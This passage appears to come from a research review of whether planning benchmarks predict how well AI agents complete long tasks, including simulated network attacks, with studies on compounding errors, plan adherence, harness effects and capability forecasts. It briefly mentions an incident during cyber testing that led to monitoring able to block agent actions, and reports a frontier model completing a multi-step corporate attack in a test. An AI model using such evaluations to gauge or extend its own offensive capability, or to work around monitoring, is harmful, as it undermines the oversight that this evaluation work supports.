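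AISI no longer allows open internet access by default in its cyber testing, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It is also adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run, as well as checks to confirm that agents can solve each task by the intended route. These precautions are sensible, but they change what the tests measure. An agent that can no longer download a tool may fail a task that an earlier agent completed, so a study that pooled results from before and after the change could mistake the effect of the new restrictions for a difference between models.

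## Why a good plan may not become a completed task

To complete a long attack, an agent has to choose a workable plan, keep to it, carry out each step correctly, notice when something has gone wrong and recover. A planning test scores only the choice of plan. Researchers have recently begun to examine the other abilities, mostly with harmless tasks such as delivering packages, tidying a simulated house or fixing software bugs.

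### The same tasks on paper and in action

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gave models the same 50 tasks in two forms. The tasks came from five domains: Blocksworld, Logistics, a robot that carries balls in two grippers, servers that must share internet traffic, and a hospital that must find beds for patients. Ten of the tasks had no solution. The models read each task in ordinary English, while a hidden formal description determined which actions were possible.

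In the written version, a model had to write a complete plan or declare the task impossible, and a validator checked the answer. In the acting version, the model worked as an agent that could use tools to inspect the current state, take one action at a time, and announce that it had finished. A single impossible action ended the attempt. The researchers tested four models, using six prompting methods for the written version and three harnesses for the acting version, for a total of 1,800 attempts. The table gives success on the 40 solvable tasks.

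| Model | On paper, plain prompt (%) | On paper, best prompt (%) | Acting, best harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 77.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0 | 65.0 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5 | 27.5 | 7.5 |

GPT-4o solved 31 of the 40 tasks on paper when the prompt asked it to reason step by step first, but only 16 when it had to act. The 95% intervals (65–90% and 25–55%) don't overlap.

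This is odd, because acting should have been at least as easy as planning in writing. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues proved this by showing how to turn any planner for the written tasks into an agent that does at least as well. The agent first makes four tool calls, which give it the same information as the written task. It then works out a complete plan before changing anything, carries out the plan in order, and reports that it has finished. The simulator follows the same fixed rules as the validator, so every action in a valid plan is possible when the agent gets to it, and the last one reaches the goal. If the planner correctly finds that a task has no solution, the agent can report that instead.

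The proof only works if the agent has enough tool calls. With K calls available, a plan π with |π| actions must satisfy

$$4 + |\pi| + 1 \le K$$

where the 4 covers gathering the information and the 1 covers the final announcement. For solvable tasks, K was 20 or three times the length of the shortest solution, whichever was larger. The longest task needed 63 actions, so the agent had 189 calls and this strategy would use only 68. A task with a two-action solution allowed 20 calls, enough for a clumsy plan of up to 15 actions. Every plan that succeeded on paper was short enough, so a lack of calls can't explain the drop from 77.5% to 40%.

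The proof shows that a better agent was possible, but it doesn't explain why these agents did worse. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed to actions one at a time, before they had a complete plan. That is plausible, but the experiment did not include a harness that made the agent write out a whole plan first, which would have tested this explanation.

The rule about impossible actions was also harsh. On a real network, a command that can't work usually produces an error message, and the agent can try something else. The researchers accept that a milder rule would have favoured the acting agents. They chose models that don't reason at length before answering, so the gap could be much smaller for current models.

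With the plain prompt, the four models came in the same order on paper as in action, although four models are very few.

### How small errors add up

A simple formula helps to show why planning may account for little of an agent's failure. Suppose that a task takes n steps, that the agent gets each step right with probability p regardless of what happened before, and that any mistake is fatal. Then

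$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{valid plan}) \times p^{\,n}$$

The example below is a task with 32 steps, as many as in the simulated corporate attack that the UK AI Security Institute uses. Its probabilities are invented.

| Case | P(valid plan) | p | P(success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Perfect planning | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Half as many execution errors | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
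| Worse planning, half as many execution errors | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.58 |

Perfect planning adds only two percentage points, while halving execution errors adds 19. The agent in the last row would do clearly worse on a planning test than the one in the first row, but would complete the attack more often. If models differ mainly in how reliably they execute, planning scores will poorly predict which ones complete the task.

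Better planning helps most when a model's plans are often wrong, and much less once nearly all of them are right. Success is proportional to the chance of a valid plan, so a model that raised that chance from 0.30 to 0.60 would double its success rate.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the part of the formula about execution around to ask how long a task a model can complete. If H is the number of steps that it can get through with success rate s, then

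$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a success rate of 50%, H is about 34 steps when p is 0.98, 69 when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999. On a test of 100 short questions, models with p of 0.99 and 0.999 would differ by about one answer, but the second model could complete a task ten times as long at the same success rate.

### Whether a better plan helps

To test whether the quality of a plan affects the result, researchers have to change only the plan. Sun and colleagues did this alongside their Agent Planning Benchmark, using 200 tasks from each of two simulated environments for conversational agents, ToolSandbox and τ²-bench. Three models attempted each task directly, then with a plan they had written first, then with a revised version of that plan. The models revised their plans after one round of criticism based on the benchmark's list of planning errors. The harness and settings were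 the same for both plans.

ToolSandbox reports how similar an agent's run is to a reference, as a percentage, and τ²-bench reports an average reward.

| Environment | Model | No plan | Original plan | Revised plan | Plans judged correct, before and after revision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | GPT-4o | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 61.5 → 84.5 |
| | Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 | 75.5 → 88.0 |
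| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 | 81.5 → 92.0 |
| τ²-bench | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 35.0 → 65.5 |
| | Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 32.5 → 62.5 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 43.0 → 83.5 |

Revising the plan raised scores by 3.4 to 5.5 points on ToolSandbox and by 0.03 to 0.07 on τ²-bench. This is causal evidence that plan quality matters, which a correlation between planning scores and results could not provide.

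But the criticism came from a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, which could also see hidden information about the correct solution. It was told not to reveal any steps, but telling a model that its plan has broken a constraint still gives it information it had failed to work out. The experiment therefore shows that giving an agent a better plan improves its results, but not how much better the agent would do if it were a better planner itself.

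The gains in execution were also small compared with the gains in planning. On τ²-bench, the share of correct plans rose by at least 30 points for every model. GPT-4o's share of correct plans almost doubled, but its reward rose by only an eighth. Only 35% of its original plans were correct, yet it earned an average reward of 0.56 with them. If every faulty plan led to failure, as the simple formula assumes, the reward should have been much lower. The agent may have repaired its plans as it went along, or the judge may have rejected some plans that were good enough.

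In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker connection when a language model rated written plans for household tasks from 0 to 3. Across all the models and methods they used, the correlation between a plan's rating and success on that task was never stronger than 0.18. DeepSeek-V4's plans had an average rating of 2.84, but an agent using them in an ordinary harness completed only 48% of the tasks. Most of the ratings must have been close to the maximum, so they varied too little to predict much. Still, a high rating from a language model doesn't guarantee that a plan will work.

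### Keeping to the plan

Oota and colleagues mainly studied whether agents follow their own plans. They tested three models on household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld), tasks on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified). The agent wrote a plan, then worked in a general-purpose loop of reasoning, acting and reading the result, and could still see the plan as it worked. A program checked whether the agent had carried out every step of the plan in order, allowing extra actions in between.

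| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 (%) | Qwen3.6-35B (%) | Gemma-4-26B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

Oota and colleagues summarise the first three benchmarks as 22–45%, but that range leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench Verified.

Agents followed long plans less often than short ones. On Mind2Web, Qwen followed 31.5% of plans with four or five steps, 17.9% of those with six or seven, and 8.6% of those with eight to ten. These figures are close to what the compounding formula gives if the agent has a 77% chance of following each step. The formula fits Gemma less well, because its rate on the same benchmark levelled off at 11–13% for plans with more than five steps.

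The percentages are rough. Two people who checked 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on 71% of them, and the program agreed with each person slightly less often. It is often hard to tell whether an agent has followed its plan when it wanders around a house and finds the mug somewhere unexpected.

An agent can leave its plan and still complete the task. DeepSeek-V4 followed its plan in 27% of ALFWorld runs but completed 48% of the tasks, so it must have succeeded in at least about a fifth of the runs without following its plan.

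#### When departing from a plan makes sense

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that are given a plan instead of writing their own. It analysed 21,120 attempts by four models to fix software bugs under eight versions of the instructions. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and test the change.

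All four models fixed fewer bugs without this plan. Repeating the plan every five steps raised success for all of them, which suggests that agents partly lose track of a plan as error messages and file contents accumulate. For two of the models, successful attempts followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones.

GPT-5 mini showed no such pattern. It often skipped the test for easy bugs, when the problem was already clear from the description, and followed the plan more closely for hard ones. Marking it down for leaving out a step would penalise a sensible decision.

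Each model also fixed some bugs only when it had no plan. In the cases Liu and colleagues examined, the standard plan led the agent to write a faulty test, and the agent then kept changing the code to pass it. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and fixed the bug, though it may have reproduced a solution from its training data.

A bad plan could do more damage than no plan. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan's instruction to reproduce the bug, DeepSeek-R1 began writing its tool calls in the wrong format, and did so on 349 of the 497 bugs. The simple formula treats planning and execution as separate, but here a small change to the plan often stopped the model from using its tools.

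#### Harnesses that enforce a plan

A harness can also make an agent keep to a plan. Oota and colleagues built four such harnesses, each for a different type of plan. The hierarchical harness divides a task into smaller goals and hands them to separate workers. The table shows how DeepSeek-V4 did on ALFWorld.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| General-purpose loop, no written plan | 0.44 |
| General-purpose loop with the agent's plan | 0.48 |
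| Three loops without a plan, with a judge choosing the best run | 0.53 |
| Harness that matches the type of plan the model chose | 0.72 |
| Hierarchical harness for every task | 0.84 |
| Search harness for every task | 0.92 |

The rise from 0.48 to 0.92 reflects more than the effect of making an agent follow its chosen plan. The search harness makes about three different plans for each task and tries each from a fresh start. A language model then picks the most promising run. When the harness matched the type of plan that DeepSeek-V4 had chosen for itself, success reached only 0.72.

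Extra attempts alone don't explain the improvement. Three runs of the ordinary loop with the same judge reached 0.53, while the hierarchical harness reached 0.84 without starting over. The benefit was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where the best harness raised DeepSeek-V4's success from 0.36 to 0.44 and three ordinary loops with a judge came close at 0.41.

Fresh starts also make the search result less relevant to a real attack. An evaluator can reset a practice network after each attempt, but an attacker who sets off an alarm at a company can't undo it.

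The same model, given the same tasks, completed about half of them with one harness and nearly all of them with another. A forecast based on a planning score therefore has to specify the harness.

### Carrying out each step

An agent with a perfect plan can also fail by making mistakes in simple steps. Sinha and colleagues isolated this kind of failure by supplying both the plan and the knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

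The models in the main experiment had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and almost all were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in over half its trials. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns.

The error rate rose as the models went on. Sinha and colleagues considered two possible causes, the growing length of the text and the presence of the model's own mistakes in it. To separate them, they edited the record of earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. The largest models were almost perfect when the record had no errors, so length hardly affected them. But every model, including the largest, did worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens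 because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more.

Models that reason before answering didn't have this problem. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about equally accurate on turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single response. The table shows how many additions each model could do in one response with at least 80% accuracy. The last column converts that number into an error rate using the compounding formula.

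| Model | Additions in one response | One error in about |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 9,750 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1,900 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 540 steps |

These models are from 2025, and the best current ones have probably improved further. So simple slips may no longer be the main reason strong agents fail at tasks with a few dozen steps.

However, the steps of an attack are much harder than adding two numbers. They also vary in difficulty, and the agent often has to choose between several reasonable commands. Sinha and colleagues say that good performance on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

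### Noticing errors and recovering

The simple formula treats every mistake as final, but many mistakes on a computer network are easy to correct. Suppose that an agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors before they do any harm. The chance of getting through each step then rises from p to

$$p' = p + (1 - p)\,r$$

With the earlier starting values (a 95% chance of a valid plan, p of 0.98 and 32 steps), repairing half the errors raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.69, and repairing 90% raises it to 0.89. Recovering well from errors can therefore raise the chance of success far more than perfect planning.

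An agent first has to notice the error. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested agents whose instructions advised them to check the current state when unsure. The agents checked it before only 7.3% of their actions, and in 58% of the attempts in which they acted at all, they never checked it. Impossible actions ended about two thirds of attempts at solvable tasks, and the agents could have avoided many of those actions by checking first.

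Asking a model to check its own work did not solve the problem. In one of the three harnesses, a separate call to the same model had to approve each action. Impossible actions still ended 66% of attempts, compared with 67% without the checker. Rejected proposals also used up tool calls, so 15% of attempts ran out of calls, up from 0.6%. The checker had only the information the agent had already seen and could not inspect the state itself.

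Sinha and colleagues had mixed results when they told models to recheck the running total on every turn. This helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks were so long that the models soon ran out of room. The Qwen models with reasoning sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of 27 papers, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) similarly concluded that adding more components to a harness does not consistently make agents more reliable.

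Feedback from outside the model may be more useful. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues propose a validator that blocks impossible actions and reports them to the agent, but they haven't tested whether agents would then recover. A command line already provides some of this feedback, such as an error when a password is wrong, but it doesn't alert the agent when it has spent an hour on a machine that won't help it reach its goal.

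Agents don't always respond sensibly, even to an obvious error. In the Agent Planning Benchmark's broken-tool cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash tried the same tool again 24% of the time, although a substitute was available.

Finding another route is a kind of planning, so planning ability matters again here, though the benchmark's scores for whole plans predicted this kind less well.

#### When errors come in clusters

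The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Self-conditioning violates this assumption and makes long tasks harder, because one mistake leads to others. Sinha and colleagues looked for this pattern in published records of failed agents and estimated that it appeared in about 20% of failures on a benchmark for general assistants, 33% on a shopping benchmark and 48% on ALFWorld. These estimates rest on their own reading of the records, and it is hard to tell from a record whether an early mistake caused a later one.

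Average success is higher when error rates differ between tasks. Suppose an agent never makes an execution error on half of its 32-step tasks and has a 4% error rate per step on the other half. Its average error rate is 2%, but it completes about 60% of the tasks, compared with about 50% if the rate were 2% on every task. A forecast based on the average error rate from short tests can therefore be wrong even if that average is correct.

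Errors can also cluster at one difficult step. Claude Mythos Preview finished the 32-step corporate attack in three of ten attempts, which corresponds to a constant per-step success rate p of about 0.963. If its errors had been spread evenly, the seven failed attempts would have stopped after about 12 steps on average, but they got through about 18. Seven attempts are too few to rule out chance, but the difference is what we would expect if some later steps were much harder than the rest.

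## Measured correlations between short tests and agent performance

Most of the experiments in the previous section tested a few models closely. To learn whether a short test predicts agents' results, researchers need scores on both kinds of test for as many models as possible. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) used 14 models' scores on 19 short benchmarks to predict their scores on four benchmarks of harmless agent tasks.

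In GAIA, an agent answers questions that require tools such as a web browser. In SWE-bench Verified, it must fix bugs in real software, and in SWE-bench Multimodal, the bug reports include images. In SWT-Bench, it writes a test that fails because of a reported bug and passes once the bug is fixed. Every model ran in the same harness.

The short benchmarks, which include PlanBench and ACPBench, cover subjects such as mathematics, coding, following instructions and reading images. They are far cheaper to run than agent benchmarks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, one PlanBench question cost less than a cent, while one SWE-bench Verified task cost about $1.19.

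### How PACE chooses its questions

For each agent benchmark, PACE selects 100 questions from a pool of more than 44,000. It first calculates the rank correlation between the models' results on each question and their agent scores. Rank correlation compares the order of the models rather than the gaps between their scores. PACE ignores the sign of the correlation, so it can also select questions that the better agents tend to get wrong.

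PACE fills some of the 100 places with the questions that have the strongest rank correlations. It chooses the rest by multiplying each question's rank correlation by how much the question contributes to the main patterns in the whole table of models and questions. It finds these patterns by singular value decomposition, a standard method of summarising a large table in a few dimensions.

A regression then turns a model's results on the chosen questions into a predicted agent score. In outline, the prediction is a weighted sum:

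$$\hat{y} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{100}x_{100}$$

Each x is the model's result on one question, and each w is the weight the regression gives that question. If a question has a weight of 0.02, answering it correctly raises the predicted success rate by two percentage points. PACE makes one prediction from each of the two groups of questions and takes a weighted average of the predictions.

This procedure could easily produce a close fit by luck. Even if no question in the pool had any real connection with agent performance, the best 100 of the 44,000 would still have correlations of about 0.77 or stronger, positive or negative, across 13 models. With 100 weights and so few models, many different sets of weights would also reproduce the known scores exactly.

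Song and colleagues therefore left out each of the 14 models in turn, chose the questions and fitted the regression using the other 13, and predicted the omitted model's agent score. The table compares PACE with two standard regression methods that choose questions and weights together. Errors are in percentage points, averaged over the four agent benchmarks.

| Method | Error on models used in fitting | Error on left-out models | Rank correlation on models used in fitting | Rank correlation on left-out models |
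|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 2.9 | 3.8 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Lasso | 0.5 | 5.7 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| Ridge | 0.8 | 5.2 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

Lasso ranked the models almost perfectly when their agent scores were used to fit it, but rather badly when those scores were held out. A published correlation between a short test and agent performance is therefore weak evidence that the test predicts how other models will perform if researchers chose the questions using the same models for which they report the correlation.

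### How well it predicts

| Agent benchmark | Mean error (points) | Rank correlation | Pearson correlation | Pairs of models ordered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 83 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 79 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 85 |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 90 |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 84 |

The Pearson correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient, the same measure calculated earlier for the five invented models. These values are much higher than the validities of tests used in personnel selection, but the comparison is a little unfair because psychologists can't choose the best 100 questions from 44,000 for each job.

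The models' agent scores were fairly close together, so even a method that cannot rank the models can have a small average error. When Song and colleagues gave Lasso the heaviest penalty they tried, its predictions had an average rank correlation of zero with the real scores, but an average error of only 7.5 points. PACE's average error of 3.8 points is roughly half that.

SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error but also the weakest correlation. This can happen when models have similar scores, because a guess near the average is never far wrong but doesn't help to rank them. With 14 models, the 95% interval around the Pearson correlation of 0.61 runs from about 0.12 to 0.86 on the usual assumptions. The rank correlation also depends on how the regression is fitted. Song and colleagues fitted it to many resampled versions of the agent scores, to allow for the limited number of tasks. Without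 that step, the rank correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.39.

Predicting a left-out model is also easier than predicting a truly new one. Eleven of the 14 models shared a developer with at least one of the other 13. When PACE predicted Claude Opus 4.6, for example, its regression was fitted to data that included Claude Opus 4.5. Fitting the regression to older models and predicting the newest ones would better match the safety question. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow when a new model differs from those used in the fitting.

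Using 500 questions instead of 25 made surprisingly little difference. The average rank correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.86, and the average error fell from 4.0 points to 3.4.

### What the planning questions contribute

Song and colleagues labelled each short benchmark with the abilities it requires, so the selected questions can be counted by label.

| Agent benchmark | Questions labelled as planning (of 100) | Of these, from PlanBench | Questions labelled as involving images (of 100) |
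|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 39 | 37 | 20 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 27 | 22 | 25 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 11 | 7 | 65 |
| SWT-Bench | 56 | 56 | 44 |

PlanBench questions made up roughly 7–9% of the pool, so PACE chose them several times as often as chance would predict for three of the agent benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, it chose them about as often as chance would predict. This is some evidence that PlanBench questions are good at separating models that also differ in agent performance.

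However, the planning label is broad. It applies to whole benchmarks, and one of the three with this label is LiveCodeBench, which tests coding. PlanBench questions also have the labels for reasoning, following instructions and checking results, so a model could do well on them for several reasons.

The last column gives a stronger reason for caution, because it shows that questions can predict performance on a task without testing the main skill the task requires. SWE-bench Verified contains only text, yet 65 of the 100 questions that best predicted it came from benchmarks that involve images. For SWT-Bench, all 100 questions came from PlanBench and the image benchmarks, so PACE predicted how well models write software tests without any coding questions. Song and colleagues explain that PACE picks questions that separate strong models from one another, which coding questions can't do when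 nearly all of those models answer them correctly.

PACE may likewise have selected the planning questions because planning helps an agent complete its task, or simply because they were hard enough to show which models were stronger in general. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to remove the planning questions and measure how much worse the predictions became, rather than just count how many were selected.

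### A contest with separate planning and execution tracks

The evidence for weak transfer comes largely from a 2025 competition to build agents for industrial maintenance, such as diagnosing faults in cooling equipment. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which every team used the same language model, Llama 3 70B. On the planning track, teams could change how the agent wrote its plan but not the software that carried it out. On the execution track, teams changed how the agent carried out the work, but the planning instructions stayed fixed.

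Teams could see their scores on 11 public scenarios. The organisers then tested each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios involving other types of equipment.

| | Planning track | Execution track |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Mean public score (%) | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Mean hidden score (%) | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Rank correlation, public with hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

On the execution track, a team's public rank did not predict its hidden rank. The leading team's score fell from 72.7% (public) to 45.5% (hidden), while two other teams' scores rose from 45.5% to 63.6%. On the planning track, public and hidden ranks were fairly similar, but scores fell by 11 points on average. Some drop was likely anyway, because the organisers chose each team's entry for its high public score.

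Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) use these figures in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* to argue that developers should judge a benchmark by how well its rankings carry over to new conditions. They call the execution result "suggestive only" and give it a 95% interval of about −0.64 to 0.45. They are right to be cautious, because with 11 scenarios one extra success moves a score by nine points, and the 13 teams had only five different public scores. Even if execution skill transferred well, a test this coarse might not show it.

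The planning figure of 0.69 compares planning entries on familiar scenarios with the same entries on new ones, so it doesn't show whether good planners are good at execution. The published final scores allow a rough check. Across the eleven teams that entered both tracks, the correlation between planning and execution scores is about 0.10. But one team came near the bottom in planning and had the best execution score, and without it the correlation rises to 0.51. The result depends too much on that team to support a conclusion in either direction.

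All of these correlations compare teams of engineers, since the model never changed. They show how well people's improvements to an agent carry over to new tasks, not whether a model that is stronger on one test will be stronger on another. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* takes a more relevant result on that question from Exgentic, a comparison of agents on six benchmarks, where rank correlations between benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Even a test in which agents carry out whole tasks can therefore be a mediocre guide to how they will rank on other whole tasks.

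### How the harness changes the ranking

PACE used one harness throughout, but in practice evaluators face agents with different harnesses. A short test of the model alone would give the same score to every agent that uses that model, even when their performance differs widely. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with the paper's own simple harness, and 62.2% with the best public harness known to use the same model.

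If a better harness helped every model equally, the ranking would stay the same and so would its correlation with a planning test. The ranking changes when a harness suits some models better than others. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how often this happens, using about 30,000 attempts from 22 agent benchmarks. They distinguished two questions that the same scores might answer:

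- Rankings of complete agents, each a fixed pair of model and harness, were very reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect.
- Rankings of the underlying models, which should hold whatever harness someone uses, had reliabilities from 0.15 to 0.84.

Adding more tasks does little to improve the ranking of models. With an unlimited number of tasks, its reliability would be

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/n_a}$$

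where σ²_M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, σ²_MA is the variance due to particular models suiting particular harnesses, and n_a is the number of harnesses tested. Suppose that the first variance is 1.0 and the second is 0.6. With one harness, reliability can never exceed 0.63, however many tasks the evaluator adds. With three harnesses, the limit rises to 0.83. In the real data, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by less than 0.10 while the set of harnesses stayed the same.

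Like random error, this also limits how strongly any short test can correlate with agent performance. Hardy and colleagues estimate that a typical single benchmark has a reliability of about 0.44 for ranking models across varied agent tasks, so the highest possible correlation would be about 0.66, the square root of 0.44. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks raises the reliability to 0.75 and the limit to 0.87. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks in their main dataset had been run with only two or three harnesses.

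Small tests can make harness effects look larger than they are. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the harness moved GPT-4o's score on a set of customer-service tasks by four tasks out of 15 (0.267). GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one harness, tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in another and came last in a third. But chance variation in a single run was about two tasks, so some of these changes in rank may be noise.

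#### Separating the model from the harness

If each harness had a known effect, evaluators could correct for it. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tried to estimate such effects for coding agents. They adapted item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of exam questions on the same scale. In their version, the probability that model m in harness s completes task j is

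$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m + \theta_s - \beta_j)}}$$

where θ_m is the model's ability, θ_s is the harness's contribution and β_j is the task's difficulty. Their estimates give Claude Opus 4.5 an ability of 2.61. On a task with a difficulty of 2.91, the average for a very hard benchmark called GSO, the formula gives it a 31% chance of success in a harness called Terminus 2 (−0.49) and a 62% chance in ForgeCode (0.77). Some of these harness estimates are poor, because 46 of the 72 harnesses appear only once in the data.

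Model ability ranges from −5.0 for GPT-3.5 to 3.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while nearly all the harnesses lie between −1.1 and 1.5. The model therefore matters far more than the harness when the comparison covers several years of progress. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that the model also explained more of the variation in Exgentic's results than the harness did. But the 15 strongest models differ by only about two units of ability, less than the spread among harnesses. Evaluators mostly want to compare strong recent models, so for them the harness can matter as much as the model.

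Ge and colleagues tested the formula on pairs of model and harness that were not in the data used to fit it, though each model and each harness appeared there in other pairs. They measured the chance that the formula gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| Test | Simple baseline | Their method | Limit with full data |
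|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs on SWE-bench Verified | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| New pairs on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| New benchmark, SWE-bench Pro | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| New benchmark, GSO | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The results for new pairs suggest that adding the two abilities together is a good approximation. This seems to conflict with what Hardy and colleagues found, but the two studies addressed different questions. Much of the success in the first two rows comes from knowing which tasks are hard and which models are generally strong, and a method can get those right while often ranking two similar models in the wrong order. Ge and colleagues also point out that each model in their Terminal-Bench data had run in only about three harnesses, which makes it hard to detect special matches between models and harnesses.

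The method's predictions were much worse on a new benchmark, even though all four benchmarks tested programming. For the new benchmark, it had to estimate each task's difficulty from the task's description, its solution and the tests used to check it. Planning puzzles and network attacks differ more than these benchmarks do, and a planning score would have to predict performance across that larger difference.

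Before a new agent had attempted any tasks, the formula's forecast of its ability was about as accurate as an estimate based on its results on ten randomly chosen real tasks. Once the agent had attempted about 40 real tasks, the forecast added almost nothing. Running that many tasks is practical for bug fixes but may not be for network attacks.

### Forecasts of agents that did not yet exist

The studies above mostly compare models that already existed, but an older line of research tried to forecast later ones. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed observational scaling laws, which predict harder abilities from public benchmark scores. They found that a single dimension, much like a weighted average, accounted for about 80% of the variance in models' scores on many benchmarks. A model's score on such a dimension is a general capability index.

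Pimpale and colleagues used a similar idea in February 2025 to forecast agent scores. They described general ability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They first drew a straight line through the ratings of the best models over time, then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score:

$$\text{rating} = a + b \times \text{date}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c \times \text{rating} + d)}}$$

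The table gives their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

| Benchmark | Simple harness, January 2026 | Best public harnesses, January 2026 | Date for 90% with the best harnesses | 95% interval for that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |

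They also forecast that agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, around December 2026. The interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, too wide to be much use as a warning.

The SWE-bench forecast was fairly accurate. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported a score of 80.9%, about six points below the January forecast for the best harnesses. That miss is smaller than the forecasting method's typical error of 9.5 points in tests on past data.

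Comparing later Cybench results with the forecasts takes more care because the simple harness allowed only 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task. The AI Security Institute's results on token budgets show that the same model can score far higher when a developer allows much more. A high Cybench score from a test with higher limits therefore wouldn't show that the forecast for the simple harness was wrong.

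An accurate forecast of this kind is also weaker evidence about short tests than it might seem. Ratings and agent scores both rise as models improve, so extending a steady trend will often give a nearly correct forecast. The tests on past data help separate the rating's predictive value from that of the general trend. Forecasts from the release date alone had a typical error of 12.5 points. Adding the Chatbot Arena rating reduced it to 9.5, and a general index made from other benchmarks reduced it to 8.2. Measures of general ability therefore improved on the release date alone, but the scores forecast in those tests came from question-and-answer benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues also warn that some of the test periods were as short as two months.

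### From ordinary agents to dangerous tasks

None of these studies correlates a planning score with results on a cyber range, in autonomous replication or in biological laboratory work. The Cybench forecast comes closest, but it relates performance on hacking challenges to a rating of general ability, not planning, and the challenges are much shorter than an attack on a whole network.

It is tempting to fill the gap by combining two known correlations. If short questions predict ordinary agent tasks, and ordinary agent tasks predict dangerous ones, short questions should predict dangerous ones too. But two correlations fix the third only within limits. If x correlates with y at r_xy, and y with z at r_yz, then the correlation between x and z must lie within

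$$r_{xy}\,r_{yz} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{xy}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}$$

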